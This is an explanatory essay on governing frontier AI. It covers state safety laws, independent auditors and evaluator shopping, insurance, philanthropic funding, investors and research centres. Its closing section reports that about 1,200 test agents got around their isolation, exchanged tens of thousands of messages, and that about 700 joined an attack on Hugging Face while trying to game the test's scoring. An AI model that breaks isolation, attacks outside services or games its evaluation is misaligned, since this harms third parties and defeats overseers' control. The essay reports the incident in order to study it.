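The first three laws come closest to a general method for making private plans binding. They mostly cover developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer writes its own framework, but breaking it after publication is illegal. It is also illegal to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or compliance, except by honest mistake. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states, which Crowell & Moring's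 *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

An attorney general's office is full of lawyers, and few of them can judge whether a test for biological weapons was any good. The laws try to compensate by making developers supply information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes several kinds:

- Developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months.
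- In New York and Illinois, they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- In California and Illinois, large developers need an anonymous channel for employees who want to report a danger, and can't punish them for using it.

California's law also lets the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Employees who suffer retaliation can sue the company themselves and recover their legal fees. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test may be more useful to an attorney general than a long framework document.

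These laws enforce whatever a company has promised, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the promise vague. A developer takes a legal risk by writing "we will not release a model that fails this test", but almost none by writing "we will consider the results of this test". Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and treated its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so it can include ambitious goals in the policy without making them legal duties. This separation is useful if it keeps companies publishing such goals, but readers need to know which document a court would enforce.

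The New York and Illinois fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. The maximum of $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that only just reaches the $500 million threshold, and about half an hour's revenue for one with $50 billion a year. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion under its 3% rule. A developer that expected to earn $100 million by skipping a promised test could decide to skip it and pay the state fine.

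But a fine is only one consequence of a violation. An investigation can uncover embarrassing emails, and its result may matter to customers, investors and people suing the company for other reasons. Several violations could also bring several fines. Anthropic (2026) proposed a better formula in the policy framework it released alongside Amodei's June essay: penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. It also wants developers to certify every year that they have followed their own frameworks, so that somebody has to check before signing.

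### What an Illinois audit will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Of the three laws that make developers follow a framework, only SB 315 requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

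The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short, how well its internal controls work and what it should improve. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it uses the model, plus five years. So the attorney general doesn't automatically see the passages the developer removed, but should be able to demand them in an investigation.

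Illinois requires more expertise from auditors than from its own officials. Auditors must have "demonstrated frontier-model safety expertise" and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That would rule out an accounting firm that knows internal controls but nothing about AI, at least if it worked alone. Together, the two requirements may also leave very few candidates, because many people with this expertise work for the developers or recently did.

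An audit of this kind can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it won't fix bad rules. Suppose a framework requires a company to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and the test consists of twenty easy questions. If staff ran the test every time and recorded the results correctly, an auditor would find that the company had complied. A good auditor might recommend a harder test, and publishing the recommendation would put some pressure on the company, but the company could decline. Illinois's audits would probably be more useful if the state also set a minimum standard for the tests.

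### California's private verifiers

California, by contrast, has dealt with the auditors first and left the question of who must hire them for later. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide what an auditor has to show to get this status, including technical expertise and independence, and when to revoke it. The auditor then has to report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. The law doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme "first-in-the-nation". That is doubtful, because Virginia approved a framework for independent verification organisations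 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

An early draft had a much stronger incentive. According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have given a certified developer a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If the developer's AI had injured somebody, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Most developers would want that protection, and they would want it from whoever gave it most easily. The victim would suffer the consequences of a careless certificate.

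The final law dropped the presumption. Its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a court treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. This is safer for victims but gives developers less reason to volunteer. A careful company might still want an audit to reassure a customer or prepare for a lawsuit, but the careless companies that most need checking can stay out.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct. Registration identifies auditors to customers but doesn't show that they know how to test an AI model. Accountants are exempt from some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board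 would investigate complaints against them.

California deliberately created a register of auditors before requiring any audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of an earlier version of the legislation, explains that the list would help to identify reliable auditors if a later law required audits. This is sensible, since a legislature can impose a duty much faster than it can find people to check compliance. But the timing is unlucky, because Illinois will need auditors in January 2028, the month California's criteria are due and a year before California's registry has to be ready. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits made for similar rules where practicable, so California may learn from Illinois.

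### Who should choose the auditor?

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. SB 813 lets auditors charge the company they assess, but the fee has to follow market rates and can't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying more for a favorable assessment. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, though, and an auditor with two or three big customers has reason to worry about losing one.

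The prospect of a job at the audited company creates a similar problem. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official summary of the signed law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favorable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

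Anthropic's June framework calls the wider problem "evaluator shopping", where companies look for whichever evaluator will ask the least of them. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their published reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. The framework also recommends pooled funding, perhaps from the whole industry, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding, shareholdings and other ties, and might have to wait before joining a company they had reviewed.

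An example with invented numbers shows why both the rating and the random assignment matter. Suppose one of five evaluators would accept 90% of weak safety arguments, and each of the other four would accept 20%.

- If developers choose, they all pick the lenient one, and 90% of weak arguments get through.
- If an agency assigns all five at random, the figure falls to 34%.
- If the agency first uses its ratings to exclude the lenient one, it falls to 20%.

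The proposal would also change how evaluators get work. They win business by being lenient when the developer chooses them, but would win it by being rigorous if an agency chose them on the basis of ratings.

Some of the best evidence for this idea comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the results to random assignment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement that an AI model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

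Rating evaluators would be difficult, too. The agency would need staff who can recognise a bad evaluation, but that is the expertise it was hoping to get from outside. If it judged evaluators by their published reasoning, it might reward good writers whose tests were weak. And if only two organisations were qualified, random assignment would only choose between two groups that both already knew the developer well.

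A developer could also accept a strict evaluator and then give it too little time. Anthropic's framework partly deals with this by letting the agency treat insufficient time or access as a violation, with remedies ranging from fines to a ban on deploying further models.

The framework suggests that agencies "could" rate and assign evaluators, but doesn't include this among the duties it proposes. The suggestion is more credible because Anthropic would lose some control over its own reviews if a government adopted it. Even without a law, Anthropic could try part of it by letting an independent body choose its next evaluator and pay that evaluator from a fund Anthropic doesn't control.

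### Insurance and contracts

An insurer may also get a company to change its behaviour by charging it less if it does. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s. Faulty wiring was costing them money, so they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment.

Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm (the numbers are invented). Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost $10 million a year. If better safeguards halved the risk, the premium would fall by $5 million, so the developer would have reason to spend up to that much on them. The insurer would send people to check that the safeguards existed, and could refuse to pay if the developer had lied.

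This works poorly for the largest risks. An insurer might cover only the first $500 million, and then the premium would be $500,000 and the safeguards would save the developer just $250,000 a year. The other $9.5 billion wouldn't affect the price. Insurers are also best at pricing frequent accidents, because they can learn from past claims, and no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes. They will probably be more useful for data leaks and faulty advice than for biological weapons.

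Insurance depends on liability too, because a developer has little to insure against if victims can't win in court. An early draft of SB 813 would have made it harder for them to win, so it might also have weakened the incentive from insurance.

A customer's contract can directly require an AI company to act in certain ways. A bank, like a government buying AI, could insist on independent tests and prompt incident reports. The bank would have to check compliance itself or pay someone to do it, and its remedies would be to end the contract or sue. But customers mostly use contracts to protect their own interests, and a bank has much more reason to care whether the model leaks its clients' data than whether it helps a stranger make a pathogen.

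Some customers want fewer restrictions. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, to allow unrestricted use of its model. Agreeing would have weakened the company's own rules.

### What limits the states?

State officials have to enforce these laws on modest budgets against some of the richest companies in the world. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that keeping track of auditors under an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, not including any testing of models, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). An attorney general also has to deal with fraud, pollution and much else, and a case against a frontier developer could occupy a team for years.

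Illinois and New York expressly bar private citizens from suing to enforce these laws, so a violation may go unpunished if the attorney general is too busy or unwilling to sue. The bar protects developers from many weak lawsuits, but it also makes whistleblowers and public audit reports more important, because they can make a violation hard to ignore.

The federal government could also override, or pre-empt, state laws. A proposal in Congress to block most state AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law.

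When Illinois passed its law in July 2026, the federal government had not challenged California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, according to Wilson Sonsini. The firm thought the Illinois law might be more exposed to a challenge because of its audits, but that one was far from certain, given the White House's changing position on AI.

Congress remains the bigger threat to state laws because it can override them without showing that they are unconstitutional. It hadn't done so as of early December, though June's bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily override some of them.

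Anthropic's position is in between. Its framework would allow pre-emption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strictest measures the framework proposes, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risks. Amodei wrote that pre-emption should be "surgical", leaving states free to legislate on child safety and consumer protection. Under the framework, obeying the federal law also wouldn't protect a company from being sued under state law. A company that only wanted to avoid state laws would probably propose weaker conditions. Much would still depend on who decided whether the federal law was strong enough, presumably Congress.

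Illinois has tried to avoid the conflict. Its law lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead if that standard matches the state's requirements for risk assessments and independent audits. Breaking the federal standard then counts as a violation of the Illinois law. Developers could avoid doing the same work twice, and the state would keep its power to punish them. But this arrangement would offer no protection if Congress passed a weaker law that overrode state laws, because the Illinois duties would be overridden too.

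## What can funders do?

The auditors that Illinois will require, and the evaluators that developers have begun to let in, have to pay their staff before they have many customers, and donors often cover the gap. One of the two outside organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on grants from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). OpenAI had to provide the access, but Coefficient Giving had already paid to keep together a team that knew what to look for.

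Funders can pay for work that others have little reason to fund, though they can't compel anyone to act. For example, a developer that paid for public comparisons of every company's models would help its rivals, and legislatures rarely pay for staff to enforce a law they haven't passed.

Funders can also attach conditions to a grant, such as publishing the results or refusing money from the companies a grantee tests. Occasionally a condition gives a funder a say in how a developer is run. Forbes India's *Change agents* describes a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so the grant secured one board vote among several for about four years.

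Different funders need different people's consent. A philanthropic foundation mostly has to satisfy its donors or trustees. A public research funder needs ministers to approve the programme, a legislature to provide the money, and a selection process that losing applicants will accept as fair. An investor has to persuade a company's other owners, and often its founder.

### Fast money and slow money

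Coefficient Giving is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

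Some of this money pays for new organisations. The largest grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a group led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after its first conversation with him. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

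Funders have reason to hurry because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. But a grant can't create experienced people that quickly, and it may draw them away from other organisations. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute when the UK government launched a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, and the move to Resolution presumably deprived the institute of that experience.

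The Alignment Project shows how much slower public money can be. It opened for applications on 30 July 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and ministers announced the first awards almost seven months later, on 20 February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers cut more than 800 applications to 101, then picked 60. The fund totals about £27 million, and no project gets more than £1 million.

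Comparing Coefficient Giving's twelve days with the UK institute's seven months isn't quite fair, because Coefficient Giving was judging one famous mathematician, while the institute was running an open competition for applicants from 42 countries. An open competition can find people the funder has never heard of.

Public funding can also stop between rounds. The UK AI Security Institute said it would take applications for a second round in the summer of 2026, then wrote on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Its smaller programmes have included the 20 seed grants announced in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, worth up to £200,000 each and at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

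A government can raise money from companies without giving them a say in the funding decisions. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund, and says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money doesn't influence which projects are selected. This claim is more believable because a government body runs the selection.

The AI Safety Fund has less of this protection. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with several philanthropic donors and a little over $10 million, and the independent Meridian Institute ran it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Private money is fast only when few people have to approve it, and this fund was no faster than the British government. Its last call for proposals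 closed in January 2025, and the Forum didn't name the 11 winners, who share just over $5 million, until December.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model could help somebody do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. The test is useful to any developer or government, so no single company had much reason to pay for it.

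### How much money is there?

The best available estimate of funders' expected giving comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants. Many of its figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The last column divides each funder's expected giving by its number of staff.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | 2026 giving per staff member |
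|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 | $14M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 | $27M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 | $125M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 8 | $13M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 | $4M |
| Six smaller funders | about $30M | about $50M | 8 | $6M |
| Total | about $550M | about $1.8B | 109 | $16M |

In Forbes India, Tuna says that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable. Even if that means only $200 billion, $1.8 billion is less than 1% of it. The comparison understates total spending on safety because it leaves out work that governments and developers pay for themselves. It also doesn't show how much safety spending would be enough, since testing a model costs far less than training one.

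Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and expects to supply about 56% of the 2026 total. If its staff think an approach is hopeless, a researcher who disagrees has few other funders to approach. Grantees may hesitate to criticise it. It also funds some of the journalism on the subject. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's primary funder.

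### Donors whose wealth is in AI companies

New donors should make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but many of them are rich because of the companies that need watching. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and has a stake in it that was worth about $130 billion after the 2025 restructuring. The foundation has little practice at giving money away, having granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year, after earlier promising $25 billion with no deadline, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

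Much of the $1 billion will go to medical research and to work on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" covers biological threats, hacking, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation says its model safety work will include support for independent testing, so Zaremba could end up choosing who gets paid to test OpenAI's models.

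Anthropic plans a charitable fund with 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $65 billion at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Little of it may go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company and that one likely use of the fund is helping with AI's effects on jobs. The company's seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price in November's stock-market listing. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

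In September Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. His forecast covers all causes, including global health and animal welfare.

Owning shares in a developer gives a donor a reason to be lenient toward it. To address this, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, which Forbes India later valued at about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. They can no longer profit personally, but they will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Investing in AI doesn't always make a donor lenient, though. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his stated priorities include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches.

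A second danger is that all these donors could lose much of their money at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading developers lost 80% of their value within two years. A foundation with $8 billion of its $10 billion in AI shares would be left with $3.6 billion. One of Chen's commenters suggests this may be fine, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in that world. That seems only partly right. A crash might slow the next generation of models, but the existing ones would still need watching, perhaps by companies that had just cut their safety teams. Funders can limit the damage by paying for several years of work in advance, before any crash.

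### Who can judge the grants?

Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Two people at the OpenAI Foundation would each have to place $125 million this year, though the foundation has been hiring. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the work by asking outsiders to recommend grants. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, one of these recommenders, Mowshowitz (2025), says he put in far more than the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied on rules of thumb.

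Overloaded staff tend to give larger grants to groups they already know. This saves time, but makes it harder for a newcomer with a better idea to get funding.

Hiring another person to judge grants is often a good use of money. Suppose a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year and handles $14 million in grants. If better choices make that money 5% more useful, the gain is worth $700,000. But anyone who can tell a good AI test from a bad one could also work on designing tests, and developers will pay them more than a foundation will.

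Small grants can be enough. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, made a $63,000 grant to a group that had built a standard format for recording the results of AI tests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has adopted the format, and the grant pays for a public dashboard where officials can compare the results.

### What US law lets donors do in politics

Suppose a donor wants Congress to pass one of the bills on outside testing. An American charity can pay for a study of whether such tests work and publish a balanced analysis of the bills. Urging senators to vote for a bill is lobbying, which the law limits. The charity may not campaign for or against a candidate.

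Public charities can choose to have their lobbying limit set by a formula. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work each year plus a declining percentage of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million can use up to $650,000 (6.5%) for lobbying, while one that spends $100 million can use up to $1 million (1%).

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, pay a heavy tax on any money they spend on lobbying. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they don't earmark the money for lobbying.

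Donors who want to do more use separate groups. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit and do some campaigning, but its donors get no tax deduction. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it can't give money to candidates and has to name its donors. Candidates can take only a few thousand dollars per election from each person, so one billionaire can't replace a thousand small donors. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* therefore tells readers of modest means that they can help candidates and partisan groups that can't accept certain kinds of institutional money.

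More political money could make things worse. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and in *The Flood*, Leicht argues that giving them much more money would look suspicious and provoke opponents. He says that heavy spending by the industry has already made some candidates avoid AI altogether. Many AI safety donors come from effective altruism, a movement for giving where it does the most good. The Trump White House has attacked the movement, so these donors' support could lose a bill some Republican votes. Leicht wants new donors to build a wider range of groups instead. That is good advice, but a donor who follows it in 2027 may get results too late for bills that Congress debates that year.

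Anthropic has ruled out using its planned fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This doesn't restrict the company itself or what its employees do with their own money.

### What can investors change?

Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few major decisions such as mergers, but not on when to release a model. They can propose a resolution asking the company to publish its test results, but at American companies most such resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore one that passes. A resolution may also have no chance of passing if one shareholder controls the vote, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him most of the votes.

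A large investment may not come with any votes. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Investors have more influence early on, when a company has few other sources of money. Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021, when it wasn't obvious that AI developers would make money. Investors in a round like that can ask for safety terms in the company's founding documents, whereas people who buy shares on the stock market have to accept the terms already in place.

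A board seat gives an investor's representative the right to see internal information, question the chief executive and vote on replacing them. But a lone director can lose every vote and usually can't reveal what they have learned. Directors must also act for the company as a whole, not for the investor who chose them.

Disclosure rules require listed companies to reveal what matters to a reasonable investor. A company that finds its model can help make a biological weapon has to reveal this if the finding threatens its sales or could lead to a major lawsuit, but not solely because the model endangers other people. Even then, the rules can only make the company describe the problem truthfully, not fix it.

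Some investors have a strong financial reason to want caution. A pension fund might hold $1 billion in an AI developer and $99 billion in other companies. If a long safety delay reduced the developer's value by 10%, the fund would lose $100 million. But if the delay also removed a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out a fifth of the fund's other investments, it would save the fund $198 million on average. The developer's founder, whose wealth is nearly all in the company, wouldn't get that benefit. So the pension fund could reasonably vote for a delay that the founder opposes, if it had a vote.

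### How should a funder spend $10 million?

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend over two years and is choosing between three projects. The prices and points here are invented.

- A testing organisation could review 12 new models. A review is worth 5 points if the developer gives the testers good access, but 1 point if they can only use the public version.
- A fellowship could place 25 experts in government. Each is worth 3 points if a regulator needs them to review models, and 1 point if they only give general advice.
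- Ten technical research projects would each have a one-in-five chance of producing a safeguard that developers adopt. Each safeguard is worth 20 points.

| What governments and companies already do | Testing | Fellowship | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers give access, but no law requires tests | 60 | 25 | 40 |
| A law requires tests, developers pay for most of them, and the regulator lacks experts | 20 | 75 | 40 |
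| Developers refuse access, and no law requires tests | 12 | 25 | 40 |

Each project comes first in one row. Testing scores only 20 in the second row because developers would have paid for eight of the 12 reviews anyway, so the grant adds four. Research has the same score in every row because it needs neither access nor a regulator. This assumes that nobody else is doing the research. If developers were already working on half of the research projects, the score would fall to 20.

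At the end of 2026, the United States is between the first two rows. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give evaluators access, and Congress has bills that would require tests but hasn't passed one. If the foundation has to commit its money now, the choice depends on how likely it thinks a law is. With these numbers, the fellowship is better above about a 39% chance, and the testing organisation is better below that. Splitting the money would be a reasonable hedge, especially since the first ten fellows will probably be better than the last ten.

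The foundation also has to consider other funders. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the testing organisation, the foundation's $10 million only frees Coefficient Giving to spend that money on its next choice. A new funder should therefore ask the big funders what they plan to support before deciding. Sharing the cost of something they already fund may still be worthwhile, because a testing organisation with two donors can survive a quarrel with one of them.

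The best choice also depends on who is giving the $10 million. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another nonprofit, for AI experts to work in congressional offices. Critics accused it of buying influence, even though it wasn't an AI company. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for the fellowship, its fellows would be helping to regulate OpenAI, and if it chose the testing organisation, it would be paying people to judge OpenAI and its competitors. The foundation might do better to fund research, even where research ranks second in the table, or to give the money to a fund like the Alignment Project and let somebody else choose.

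## What can research centres do?

University groups, independent institutes and nonprofit evaluators influence AI governance only when somebody with more power uses their work. They can't order a developer to do anything, and they seldom have money to give away. A company or government might use a centre's work because the centre knows more about a subject, has no stake in the answer, or has seen evidence that other outsiders haven't.

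Research centres find it hard to combine expertise, independence and access. The best evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. A centre needs a company's permission to see that evidence, which gives it a reason not to annoy the company. A professor who has never signed a confidentiality agreement is free to criticise anyone but may know nothing about a company's next model.

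Centres also need the consent of their own universities, because donors can't do much for a centre that isn't allowed to hire. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn worked on their paper about superintelligence, closed in April 2024. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring since 2020.

### From a proposal to a law

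The most successful proposal from a research centre is probably the if-then commitment, the basis of most safety frameworks. In 2023 ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team that became METR later that year, worked out the idea under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published its own version that September and credited ARC Evals with the framework that inspired it.

Other developers copied it, and since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The idea went from a nonprofit to state law in less than two and a half years.

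The idea of if-then commitments spread partly because companies could adopt it before anyone had worked out the details. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases and then improves. He argues that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risk, so companies should try something, notice what goes wrong and revise it. He asks critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions they list.

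But a company that can easily revise its policy can also weaken it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early example. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 safeguards, and the warning signs that would call for them, by the time a model needed ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy had only high-level thresholds for ASL-4. The company said the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. In February 2026 it also dropped the pledge to pause.

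So the duty to publish a plan and follow it became law, but the pause that gave the original proposal most of its force did not. METR could object to the changes but had no vote on them. A centre in that position should probably decide early which part of its proposal matters most, and try to get that part into a law or contract while companies are still enthusiastic.

### Measuring what models can do

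Centres also design measurements that companies and governments use. OpenAI arranged for outsiders to test GPT-5 before its release, and their tests included METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. A minister can understand this more easily than a benchmark score.

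The measure needs hard enough tasks, and METR had already warned by May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. More generally, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that evaluations get less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A centre that gives a government a single number should therefore explain what the number leaves out.

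An independent centre can compare companies that would never let each other examine their internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable in-house models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would pursue goals of their own.

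### What can a university do with little computing power?

A lot of useful research needs only documents, mathematics or small experiments. But the research on OpenAI's agents described below used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, enough to pay several doctoral students for a year. A typical university group can't afford that, let alone the cost of training a frontier model.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company on what it discloses. OpenAI earns one point for naming the program that collects its training data from the web and explaining how website owners can opt out. The study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues also relied on public documents, and the model of the AI race needs only algebra. Lawyers can work out the terms of an antitrust exemption. Researchers who speak Amharic can test whether a public model's safeguards work in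 that language, and universities can study the inner workings of smaller models whose weights are public.

Outside researchers can't see how a company trains an unreleased model or whether its staff follow the safety framework. But they don't need the company's help for most of their work, so the company has less influence over what they write. An academic centre would probably do better to concentrate on questions it can study from outside than to run a smaller version of the tests that METR can run with inside access.

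Universities and institutes also train people who move into government. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit that ARC Evals belonged to, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. A centre with no access to developers can still train an official who later has the legal power to demand that access. But the centre loses some of its best people this way, and companies also hire them, as Google DeepMind did when Dafoe left Oxford.

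### The Hugging Face investigation

The July attack on Hugging Face gave outside researchers an unusual chance to investigate a serious incident. METR then called for independent investigations of such cases, covering both what the agents did and what in their training caused it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on 29 July.

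Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions that the agreement allowed them to answer. Six closely followed METR's earlier proposal, and included which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It had, because some of its target programs (30% to 40%, by its creators' estimate) were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was fair, though its answer also puts some of the blame on the test.

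The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had worked out how to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

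OpenAI planned for two days at its offices but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth. For the first two visits they had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. With these, the investigators could estimate that over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack had joined in.

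They still couldn't check several things:

- They couldn't run the unreleased model themselves. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
- They could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't search its systems.
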